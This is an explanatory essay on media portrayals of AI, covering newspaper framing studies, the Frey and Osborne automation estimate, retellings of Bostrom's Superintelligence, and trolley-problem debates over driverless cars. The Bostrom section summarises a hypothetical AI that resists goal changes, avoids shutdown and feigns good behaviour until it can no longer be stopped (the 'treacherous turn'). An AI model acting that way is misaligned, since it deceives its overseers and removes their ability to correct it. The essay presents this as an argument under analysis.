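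Zai and colleagues instead looked at who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists did so themselves in about 63% of cases, and people from business in only 13%. Among interpretations that didn't come from journalists, business accounted for about 36%, which is close to the British figure. The journalists' own interpretations may also owe something to the press releases they had read.

Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics in their coverage of AI, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. These concerns have little in common with the machine uprising in *The Terminator*.

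Newspapers also contributed to excitement about AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al., 2026), a study of 208 articles from three leading American newspapers, points out that the news media both reflect hype and add to it.

### Terminators in the news

Many people believe that journalists could not write about AI without bringing in the Terminator, and Javorsky's remark about the early articles on her organisation's work is typical. The blogger skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, likewise wrote that press reports on catastrophic risks from AI often compared them to popular science fiction, but neither skluug nor Javorsky counted how many articles made such references.

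Of the 64 stories Obozintsev studied, nine (14%) referred to a fictional AI, with four mentions of the *Terminator* films and three of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Journalists tended to mention the Terminator when writing about autonomous weapons, and HAL when writing about machines that sound or think like people. One article in *The New York Times* used the phrase "The Terminator Conundrum" to describe a debate within the American military over how much independence to give autonomous weapons.

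Most articles about AI mentioned no fictional machine, but articles about its dangers may have mentioned one more often. Five of Obozintsev's 21 stories with a Pandora's box frame referred to fictional AI, compared with four of the other 43. These numbers are small and the coding of this frame may be unreliable, but the pattern would explain Javorsky's recollection. Someone who followed AI through the business pages could go months without seeing the Terminator mentioned, but a person who campaigns on the dangers of AI mostly reads, and appears in, the articles likely to mention it.

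Obozintsev counted words, but the usual complaint about AI coverage is that robots illustrated nearly all of it. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, a German study published in April 2025, is the nearest thing to a test of that complaint. It covers 818 images that six print publications used with articles on AI in 2019 and in 2022–23. Human figures dominated, which is decent evidence against the complaint, at least in Germany. But the articles were about AI in general, and a magazine that usually showed people could still have used menacing robots for stories about human extinction.

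Nobody seems to have counted how often reports on AI risk used Terminator pictures. Horvathova's *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* examines how British news media presented AI as a threat to human existence, but it is a close reading of selected articles and does not measure how common anything was. The claim about Terminator pictures therefore rests on the memories of people who had reason to dislike them.

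### Popular science

Studies of popular-science magazines and websites are much harder to find than studies of newspapers. Nguyen and Hekman's study comes closest, since it includes *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, which explain new technology to general readers. Its tone scores were slightly more positive for *Gizmodo* (0.32) and *Wired* (0.08) than for *The Guardian* (−0.02) and *The New York Times* (−0.15). These differences are small compared with the variation between articles within each outlet, so many *Wired* articles were gloomier than many *Guardian* ones.

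Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the two newspapers' left-leaning politics made them more critical of technology companies. The choice of subjects may matter just as much, since a site that reviews gadgets will use many favourable words about AI without taking a view on its long-term dangers.

The technology press and the newspapers overlapped. Cade Metz wrote close to 200 articles about AI for *Wired* and *The New York Times*, and a handful of prolific writers like him produced a large part of the coverage. This evidence does not cover science magazines or popular books on superintelligence or the end of work. Readers of these books and magazines may have encountered the argument for loss of control at a length that no newspaper would allow.

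### After ChatGPT

Zai and colleagues studied articles from eight newspapers, half of them tabloids, published up to 17 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Human coders found that the most common frame was AI as a source of progress, with 35.5% of the total, followed by uncertainty about the technology and its limits, with 16%. They also found that favourable positions clearly outnumbered unfavourable ones.

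Extinction became headline news within months. In June 2023 the cover of *Time* read "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I highlighted. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* also cites a headline about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" that would "Rise Up Like the Terminator!" These examples show that the killer-robot frame survived into the age of chatbots, but Freethink chose them because they were extreme. Nielsen mentions early research which found that British headlines about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, alternated between promises of solutions to social problems and warnings of imminent danger.

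A much larger count suggests that only a minority of news coverage still concerned AI takeover. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms described in online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles that reported harm, 37% covered social, economic or environmental damage, including growing inequality. Another 31% covered deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20% covered failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes both human extinction and chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break.

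Allaham and colleagues found that coverage within that category varied with the outlet's politics. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones were more concerned with dangerous capabilities, and some warned of extinction or of losing control over human civilisation. The category's total alone would not show this difference.

The earlier and later studies differ too much for a comparison between them to show the effect of ChatGPT. Zai and colleagues counted both praise and criticism in eight selected newspapers. Allaham and colleagues analysed only harms, and they could download just 17.5% of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. They also did not separate the months before ChatGPT from those after it. Still, we can say with some confidence that warnings of extinction went from marginal to prominent, while most reporting on harm continued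 to be about jobs, misuse, bias and other more immediate matters.

### Why newspaper tone is a poor stand-in for public opinion

Fast and Horvitz called their paper a study of "public perception" and used *The New York Times* as a proxy for public opinion. This was understandable, since nobody had been polling people about AI since 1986. Their check on Reddit gives the proxy some support, but only for the direction of one trend over five or six years, and only among people who chose to write about AI online.

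A direct comparison of news and tweets gives less reason to treat news coverage as a guide to public opinion. In *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots*, Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues (2019) scored about 17,000 news items and 38,000 tweets about robots by their positive and negative words, then used software to group similar items. The news fell into neutral and positive groups. The tweets were also positive overall, but included a distinctly negative group with about 10% of the total. Twitter users are not representative of the public, and the tweets dated from 2018 while the news went back to 2011. Even so, a researcher who relied on the news alone would have missed the hostile group.

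Polls showed more alarm than the newspapers did. Obozintsev cites a 2017 survey of 2,200 Americans by the polling company Morning Consult, in which half agreed that AI "is humanity's greatest threat" and 31% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, so the true level of alarm was probably lower. Even so, it would have been hard to predict that answer from press coverage, which was mostly about progress and new products.

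Several things could produce such a gap. Companies supplied many of the stories, so articles partly reflected their tone. Most people did not read the newspapers that researchers tend to study. Counting articles also gives each one equal weight, but an interview in which Stephen Hawking says that AI could end the human race may stay with a reader longer than fifty reports on start-up funding. People can also like their voice assistants, and the articles about them, and still expect AI to turn out badly in the long run.

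Newspaper coverage of AI was mostly upbeat, so its general tone is hard to blame for public fear. This makes films and television a more plausible cause, but it does the same for the well-publicised warnings of scientists and entrepreneurs, which newspapers printed amid otherwise cheerful coverage.

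## Podcasts, explainer videos and talk shows on job loss and superintelligence

A newspaper article about AI might give one paragraph in twenty to a warning, while a podcast or online video could spend fifteen minutes or two hours on it and leave out the product launches. Several of the best-known programmes drew on two academic works from Oxford. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Frey and Osborne thank in their paper, argued that people might lose control of machines much cleverer than themselves. Popularisers changed both claims, sometimes by adding robots.

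### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne started from an American government database of the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt sure about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, given plenty of data, and a 0 if not. Of the 70, 37 got a 1, as Coelli and Borland note in *Behind the headline number* (2019).

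Frey and Osborne then chose nine ratings from the database to represent three things machines did badly: handling objects in awkward surroundings, being creative and dealing with people. The ratings included finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical program to predict the 1s and 0s from these ratings. It gave each occupation a score, *f*, and converted it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−f), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means about 88%. They applied the program to 702 occupations, which covered about 97% of American employment.

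*The Future of Employment* classed every occupation with a probability of automation above 70% as high risk. These occupations employed 47% of workers, while medium-risk occupations employed 19% and low-risk ones 33%. The high-risk share depends heavily on the cut-off. For example, every cashier in the country would have counted towards it if the program had put cashiers at 71%, but none would have at 69%. So the 47% is not a forecast of unemployment or the chance that any particular worker will lose their job.

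To test the program, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the experts' labels followed a pattern, but it cannot show that the experts were right, because nobody had yet built machines that could do most of these jobs. The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, written to demonstrate the research's influence, says only that the test showed the results to be "at least self-consistent".

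In one case, the experts had thought waiters were safe from automation, but the program classified them as at risk. Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that events had proved the program right, because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had opened in 2016. One chain is weak evidence about a whole occupation, and Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

### What the estimate did not claim

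Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They asked what machines could do, and left out wages, equipment costs, regulation and public resistance. They also ignored any new work that automation might create, and the possibility that a machine would take over only some of a person's tasks.

Frey and Osborne were less careful in their conclusion, which describes the jobs at risk as ones that could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", so popularisers did not invent the deadline they attached to the number. By 2018 Osborne and Frey were insisting that the study "wasn't even a prediction", but their own institution, the Oxford Martin School, said in *Robot-proof* (2019) that they had made "a startling prediction". Frey also complained to the New Statesman that people had misunderstood the study, and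 distinguished between jobs at higher risk of automation and jobs that will be automated.

### Why later estimates were lower

In *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. They used a survey in which workers in 21 countries reported what they did at work. They estimated how the American respondents' tasks related to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, then calculated a new probability for each person. Only 9% of American jobs now counted as high risk. They thought this was mainly because even people in occupations previously rated high risk did some work that was hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face.

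Nedelkoska and Quintini, in *Automation, skills use and training*, did a similar analysis for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, using a finer classification of occupations. They estimated 14% across 32 countries, which IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) puts at more than 66 million workers.

Osborne and Frey doubted that one lorry driver's work differs much from another's. They also pointed out that employers simplify work to suit machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in the developed world eventually used tractors. This argument is reasonable for the long run but weaker for the next ten years. They also objected to the 9% estimate because Arntz and colleagues included sex, education and income among their predictors.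 A female taxi driver with a doctorate is therefore rated safer than a man who has driven a taxi for decades, although a driverless car would replace either of them.

The gap between 14% and 47% also looks larger than it is, because both numbers depend on the 70% cut-off. In the OECD study, another 32% of jobs had a probability between 50% and 70%, so a 50% cut-off would have raised its estimate to 46%. Frey and Osborne's estimate would have risen too, but they had fewer jobs near the middle, because their program put most occupations close to 0 or 100%.

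All of these studies use the original 70 labels, directly or indirectly, so none of them independently checks those labels. Coelli and Borland thought the labels were the main weakness. The experts had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, even though the official job description includes giving advice and designing financial systems. The experts also had to assume that the necessary data was available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland then looked at American employment from 2013 to 2018. After controlling for how routine each occupation was, a measure economists already used to predict the effects of computers, they found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities did not help explain which occupations had grown or shrunk. Five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two, but the result gives little reason to prefer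 those probabilities to the older measure.

*The Future of Skills*, a 2017 report that Osborne himself co-wrote, gave a lower figure, with about a fifth of workers in occupations likely to shrink.

### Horses, bots and a mermaid doctor

In August 2014 CGP Grey, an American who makes explanatory videos, released *Humans Need Not Apply* on YouTube. It had 1.5 million views within days, according to Fortune (2014), and more than 18 million by June 2026. Grey compares workers to horses, which did not find new jobs after the car arrived. Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry About Our Jobs* quotes him as saying that "mechanical minds" will push people out of the economy as mechanical muscles pushed out horses, "not immediately, not everywhere", but in large enough numbers to be a huge problem.

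Grey kept the idea that machines could do much existing work, but dropped the distinction between what they could do and what employers would have them do. Near the end, he shows a list of occupations that make up 45% of the workforce and compares that figure with the 25% unemployment of the Great Depression. He was comparing jobs a machine might one day do with people who were actually out of work, a comparison Frey and Osborne had declined to make.

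Journalists connected the video to the Oxford estimate and described the estimate even more loosely. Slate's article about the video, reposted in Gerd Leonhard's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2014), began with the 47% figure, credited it to *The Economist* and warned readers that robots would probably take their jobs. It listed actors and editors among the threatened occupations, but Frey and Osborne had put most arts and media jobs in the low-risk group and had used acting as an example of work that machines were unlikely to take over soon.

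Grey disagreed with Frey and Osborne's paper about creative work in general, and he has turned out to be nearer the truth. Grey told viewers that a program had composed the music they had been listening to. David Cope wrote that program, and Frey and Osborne also mention his earlier composing software. They thought that highly creative occupations would probably be safe for decades. They concluded that a computer could easily produce something new, but that nobody could tell it precisely enough what people value. Programs that learn from examples have since overcome much of that difficulty.

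The video features many robots, none of them killer robots. Grey's examples include driverless cars and Baxter, a factory robot that Frey and Osborne also describe, but he also uses the word "bots" for software that trades shares. kottke.org's *Humans need not apply* quotes him saying "this stuff isn't science fiction". He used the vocabulary of science fiction to tell a story about economics, in which the danger came from competition between firms.

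The horse comparison is memorable but poor economics. *The ownership of the machines* (2014), a reply on the economics blog Digitopoly, reminded viewers who felt sad for the horses that there are now simply fewer of them. The human population does not shrink in that way when employers need fewer workers. Unlike horses, people can also own machines, buy what machines produce and vote for a share of the proceeds. None of this guarantees that they will find work, but who owns the machines matters as much as what the machines can do.

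John Oliver took a calmer view on his satirical programme *Last Week Tonight* in March 2019. He acknowledged that automation had cost manufacturing jobs but told viewers it was "neither entirely scary nor entirely new", as Time reports, citing cash machines and automatic telephone exchanges. He recommended retraining, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs and a larger tax credit for people on low incomes. The segment had more than 4.3 million YouTube views within four days, according to *John Oliver’s Segment on Jobs and Automation Doesn’t Quite Get It Right* (Ohlson, 2019). Ohlson was writing for an American manufacturing lobby group, which thought Oliver had told only part of the story.

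Some of the distortion happened after the broadcast. Time reported that the Oxford study found "up to 50% of human jobs" were at high risk, although the study's estimate covered only one country. Time also quotes Oliver as saying that American manufacturing now produces twice as much "with one-third fewer workers". Brown, in *John Oliver Gives Kids a Tough Lesson on A.I. and Robot Job Losses*, writes that it does so with a third of the jobs, so a reader would think that manufacturing had lost two-thirds of its workers rather than one-third.

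In 2015 the BBC worked with Frey and Osborne on "Will a robot take your job?", an online tool that let people look up the estimate for their own occupation. The University of Oxford reports that it had 1.3 million views on the first day and 2 million within a week. Despite the words "your job" in its title, the tool gave everyone in an occupation the same figure, which did not account for the differences between them.

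The decade or two that Frey and Osborne gave is not yet over, so employment in 2026 cannot settle the matter. They listed telemarketers among the high-risk occupations, so call centres are a fair place to look for early effects. If call-centre workers lose their jobs gradually and most find other work, the outcome will be much as Oliver suggested. Grey's comparison with horses would fit better only if most of those workers found no other work.

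### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a long and abstract book, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Its central argument starts with a machine that becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, perhaps so fast that it gets far ahead of everyone before they can react. Greater intelligence would not by itself give the machine better goals, because almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, the machine would usually have reason to keep running, prevent people from changing the goal and acquire resources, because all of these would help it succeed.

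Bostrom argues that a goal can sound harmless and still be disastrous when a very capable machine pursues it literally. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins, and one told to make paperclips might turn the whole planet into paperclips. Testing might not reveal the problem. A machine that is still weak, and expects people to interfere if it misbehaves, has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

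This argument about loss of control depends on many conditions. Bostrom's preface warns that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". The economist Robin Hanson doubted one of the conditions, that a single system could get so far ahead of the rest of the world so quickly. If he is right, people would have more chances to notice and correct a badly chosen goal, though the other steps of the argument would not be affected.

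### Four retellings

Tim Urban retold the argument in January 2015 in two very long posts on his illustrated blog, *Wait But Why*, where he explained that films had misled people by making the danger look silly. He kept the speed and the indifferent machine but replaced the paperclips with a story. A small company builds Turry, an AI with a robotic arm that writes friendly notes by hand. Its only goal is to write more notes and write them better. The staff connect it to the internet for an hour. About a month later everyone on Earth dies, and Turry keeps writing notes.

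Urban's version includes a robot arm, but the arm hurts nobody, and the killing follows from the AI's goal. The story also includes a treacherous turn, which a summary might easily have omitted. But Urban leaves out most of Bostrom's uncertainty. He presents the future largely as a choice between extinction and immortality, while Bostrom also devotes a chapter to worlds in which many powerful systems compete and none takes over.

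The writer and podcaster Sam Harris gave a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, which lasts less than 15 minutes and has had millions of views. He showed a picture of menacing robots and said the likely problem was that a slight difference between machines' goals and ours could destroy us, not that machines would become "spontaneously malevolent". He compared this to how people treat ants, which they do not hate but kill "without a qualm" when ants get in the way of a building.

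The ant analogy illustrates how an indifferent machine might treat us if its goals conflicted with ours, but not why they would conflict. Bostrom argues in his book that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to want resources and to avoid being switched off, but Harris largely leaves this out. He does discuss job loss, warning that even a perfectly safe superintelligence could cause unprecedented unemployment and inequality. He covered the subject at greater length in interviews on his own podcast, including one with Bostrom.

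Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in 2014, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". When he appeared on the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, he used little of the book's reasoning. Musk said that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that "nobody listened". He predicted that people would not control a superintelligence, but gave little explanation of why. In the near term, he thought people were more likely to use AI as a weapon against each other, a danger that fits the killer-robot frame even when no robot is involved. Rogan remarked that the conversation sounded like a scene from a film in which the robots take over.

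The interview has had tens of millions of views on YouTube, a far larger audience than a philosophy book could expect. But it lasted more than two hours and covered tunnels, electric cars and much else, and the press focused mostly on Musk smoking marijuana during it. The view count is therefore a very poor measure of how many people took in a warning about AI.

*The End of the World with Josh Clark*, a ten-part podcast that began in November 2018, stayed closer to its academic sources. Clark, already well known as a presenter of *Stuff You Should Know*, interviewed Bostrom and other philosophers and gave AI its own episode. He explained how a machine that improves itself could escape human control without anyone intending harm. The series also covered biotechnology, physics experiments and natural disasters, so listeners met AI as one of several threats to human survival, much as Bostrom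 treats it in his wider work, rather than as a new version of an old film plot.

### The missing count

Urban and Harris used the familiar robots mainly to explain what they did not mean, so these examples do not support the idea that popular media simply turned expert warnings into robot stories. But the examples are selected and famous, and thousands of forgotten episodes may have been much cruder or duller. Researchers have counted portrayals of AI in films and newspapers, but nobody seems to have published a comparable content analysis of podcasts or YouTube videos from before ChatGPT.

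A proper sample would draw episodes at random from a list of the period's shows and channels, including small and defunct ones. A search for "AI" in the titles would miss conversations like Rogan's with Musk, so researchers would need transcripts. They would have to code passages instead of whole episodes, because a three-hour conversation may contain four minutes on AI. They would also have to record loss of control separately from robot attacks, and note whether a speaker was endorsing, joking about or rejecting an idea. Otherwise Harris's picture of robots would be counted as an example of the idea he was arguing against. The sample should also include podcasts about driverless-car dilemmas, which a search for superintelligence or unemployment would miss.

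Measuring the audience would be harder still. A podcast download does not show that anyone listened, one enthusiast can account for many views of a video, and few podcasters published their figures. Researchers could report the results both with every episode counted equally and with popular episodes counted for more. Even then, they would know only what people could have heard, not whether Grey's viewers, for instance, became more worried about their jobs.

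## The trolley problem and driverless cars

The trolley problem comes from a philosophy article about abortion. Its application to driverless cars spread mainly through magazines, radio, a television comedy and an online game, mostly between 2012 and 2018. It was almost absent from the films and series that Noessel studied, and received little space in newspapers.

### What Foot and Thomson wanted to know

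The British philosopher Philippa Foot published *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* in 1967, the year Britain legalised abortion (Edmonds, *Thought experiment 10*, 2025). She examined a doctrine that Catholics used in the abortion debate. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm that he foresees but does not want, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm deliberately.

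Foot tested the doctrine by comparing a judge with the driver of a runaway tram. Rioters will kill five hostages unless the judge finds a culprit for a crime, and he can save them only by framing and executing an innocent man. The driver can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and anyone on the track he chooses will die. Either man could act so that one person dies instead of five. Foot asked why we say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one workman, when most of us would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed.

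Defenders of the doctrine answer that the judge needs his victim to die and the driver does not. If the man on the track managed to cling to the tunnel wall, the driver would not leap off and "brain him with a crowbar". Foot came to prefer another answer, based on the difference between a duty not to injure people and a weaker duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would injure one man to help others, which is much harder to justify.

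The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976 and made it harder in 1985 by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he injures nobody and only fails to help the five. Foot's answer seems to imply that he may not touch the switch, but most people think he may, even though they don't think a surgeon may cut up a healthy man to supply five patients with organs. Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem* that philosophers usually use the term for the puzzle of why cases like these two differ.

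The tram driver's choice was therefore the easy case in Foot's comparison. Most writers on driverless cars kept that case, left out the judge and the surgeon, and asked whom the car should hit.

### From philosophy to the road

In November 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus published an early driverless-car version of the trolley problem in The New Yorker. In it, a car must endanger either a school bus full of children or its own owner. That same month, according to Lester's *A study on driverless-car ethics offers a troubling look into our values*, the psychologist Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan first met in person, in a driverless car in Abu Dhabi. They later ran the best-known studies of the subject with the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon.

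Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies robot ethics, gave a more ordinary example in his 2013 Atlantic article *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*. He imagined a small branch sticking out over an empty road. A human driver would drift across the centre line to avoid it. An automated car might stop abruptly because the law forbids crossing the line, and the car behind might run into it.

In October 2015, MIT Technology Review covered an early draft by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan under the headline *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill*. The article said carmakers had to solve "an impossible ethical dilemma" before such cars could become widespread. The legal website Lawfare called the headline provocative and pointed out that Marcus had raised similar scenarios years earlier. The prediction was wrong, since driverless taxis became common in several American cities without anyone solving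 the dilemma.

The American radio programme Radiolab covered the original puzzle in about 2006, with both the switch and a version in which someone must push a large man off a footbridge. It returned to the subject on 26 September 2017 in *Driverless Dilemma* (Aronczyk and Habte, 2017). According to the transcript in Radiolab's *Annotating Driverless Dilemma*, the psychologist Joshua Greene described driverless cars as the trolley problem "finally come to life". The host, Jad Abumrad, then told listeners about Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes safety manager who had caused an uproar in October 2016. When a reporter asked him what a driverless Mercedes would do in such a dilemma, he replied, "If you know you can save one person, save that one person." Many people took him to mean the person in the car. Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, soon denied that its cars would put passengers first.

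The Radiolab presenters then imagined cars comparing their passengers just before a crash, one carrying a rich banker and the other a busload of children. Near the end, Abumrad said such dilemmas would be "super rare" and that driverless cars would probably prevent a vast number of deaths. This fairly summarized the engineers' view, but it followed a long and vivid account of the opposite worry. Radiolab's *Driverless Dilemma* (2023) repeated the story six years later.

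Three weeks after the 2017 broadcast, nearly 4 million Americans watched "The Trolley Problem", an episode of the television comedy *The Good Place*. Chidi, a dead ethics professor who cannot make decisions, teaches the puzzle to a demon, who then makes him live through realistic simulations of it. The episode involves a tram rather than cars, but journalists connected it to driverless cars. Science Friday's *Self-Driving Cars Are Bringing The Trolley Problem Into The Real World* (2018), a 12-minute radio segment, began by telling listeners that fans of the show had probably heard of the problem.

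### Cars people approve of but would not buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in June 2016, reported six online surveys. The 1,928 participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The number of lives mattered, since only 23% in the second survey approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. In the third, participants imagined sitting in the car with another person, in some cases a relative. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale.

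Participants in the third survey rated their likelihood of buying different self-driving cars on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and a relative to save more people. Bonnefon and his co-authors called this a social dilemma, because people wanted others to use the self-sacrificing cars while they rode in safer ones.

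A government could try to solve this by requiring every driverless car to minimise deaths, but participants disliked that idea too. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the rule might increase deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of cars that crash less often.

The conflict between approving of these cars and being willing to buy one is convincing because it appeared in several differently worded surveys. The prediction about delay is much weaker, since participants were imagining a car that nobody sold, shortly after reading about their own death in it, and few people buy cars under those conditions. Bonnefon and his co-authors cautioned that the gap reflected opinion when the issue was still new to the public.

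They also wrote that machines in science fiction often care too much about the greater good, whereas their participants expected the opposite. Participants thought cars should minimise casualties, but were less confident that manufacturers would program them to do so. Their answers showed no sign that films had taught them to expect ruthless calculation.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, an online game about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The player sees what happens if the car stays on course and what happens if it swerves, then clicks on the outcome they find preferable. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

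The game varied nine features. Six concerned the characters: their number, species, sex, age, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to save them, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. A session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of which the program drew from about 26 million possibilities. Because the game varied the features independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered while averaging over the others.

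The researchers measured each preference as the difference between the probability of sparing characters with a feature and the probability of sparing characters without it. For youth the difference was 0.49, which means that when a dilemma set young people against old ones, players spared the young about three times in four. Players also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and saving more people over fewer. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

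These averages hid differences between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their players' answers and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Players in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Players in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and countries with French influence, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Players in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

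Forty million decisions make the estimates very precise without making the players representative. People came to the site because the subject interested them or a friend had shared a result, and only about a fifth gave details such as age and income. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was self-selected and probably resembled the internet-connected, tech-savvy part of the population. They were somewhat reassured that the results were consistent with known cultural differences. That is reasonable support for the comparison between countries, but weaker evidence of what a whole population would choose.

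The design also gave players no way to ask the car to ignore age or status, though someone indifferent to status could have chosen based on another feature. A preference for executives over homeless people in these data therefore does not show that many players wanted carmakers to build that preference into cars.

The Moral Machine was popular media as well as research. After each session, players saw which character they had spared most and how they compared with others, and they could share the results. Rahwan told PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?* that discomfort was "exactly the intended purpose". The game presented driverless cars as a trolley problem to millions of people and recorded their choices, but it did not measure whether they considered such dilemmas an important danger.

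### Rare dilemmas and everyday risks

Engineers objected that a well-designed car should almost never face such a choice. It should obey the traffic laws, keep its distance and approach a crossing slowly enough to stop. If someone steps out, braking is usually the best response, because it reduces the force of any collision and does not send the car towards somebody else. The dilemmas in the Moral Machine depended on the car's brakes having failed.

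A real car also cannot identify with certainty who is in front of it or predict what will happen to them. Raj Rajkumar, an engineer whom Radiolab interviewed, called the sensors of 2017 "pretty basic". In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American investigators found that its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, and was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The car did not face a moral choice, because its software never predicted that it would hit a pedestrian.

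Awad and colleagues conceded that certainty about both the characters and their fates was "technologically unrealistic". Fifty years earlier, Foot had similarly noted that in real life the man on her tram driver's track might escape. Some philosophers think this uncertainty makes trolley cases a poor guide to decisions about risk. Others, including two contributors to Lillehammer's collection, try to extend the old principles by treating imposing a risk as a kind of harm in itself.

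In Stanford CIS's *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme*, Lin praised the trolley problem as a way to introduce engineers to ethics, but warned that its whimsical tone and fame can keep people from considering other dilemmas.

Defenders replied that ordinary driving distributes risk too. When a car overtakes a cyclist, leaving more room protects the cyclist but may bring the car closer to oncoming lorries. A single manoeuvre will probably hurt nobody, but a fleet repeats it millions of times, and, as one of the researchers told Inside Science, "either more cyclists will die, or more passengers will die". The researchers called this the statistical trolley problem. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan later replied to engineers in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. The title refers to the metal frames on the front of some cars, which can protect the vehicle at the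 expense of pedestrians.

Speed is an even simpler case. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It stops in about 9 metres from 30 km/h and in about 21 metres from 50 km/h. If a child runs out 15 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, while the faster one is still travelling at about 32 km/h when it hits her. Whoever set the software's speed limit had already weighed the child's safety against the passengers' time, without anyone having to choose between two victims.

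This reply supports the claim that driving software involves ethical decisions, but it does not justify most of the questions in the Moral Machine. A programmer deciding how much room to give a cyclist needs to know how passing distance affects injuries to each group of road users, and the public's preference for sparing doctors or athletes does not help with that decision.

### What Germany and the European Commission adopted

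In 2016 the German transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. Their first priority was to improve safety for all road users, and under them the authorities should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

The commission accepted some of the Moral Machine players' preferences about dilemmas and rejected the rest. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, and players had on average strongly preferred saving humans over pets. Rule 8 says that nobody can fully standardise a genuine choice between one human life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or sex, which contradicts the players' strong preference for saving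 the young. It also forbids setting victims off against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which would seem to rule out swerving onto a pavement to save the passengers.

Germany's July 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this binding. A driverless vehicle must have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it must endanger one person or another, it may not choose between them based on personal characteristics. The law does not specify whether five lives count for more than one, the numbers in Foot's original problem.

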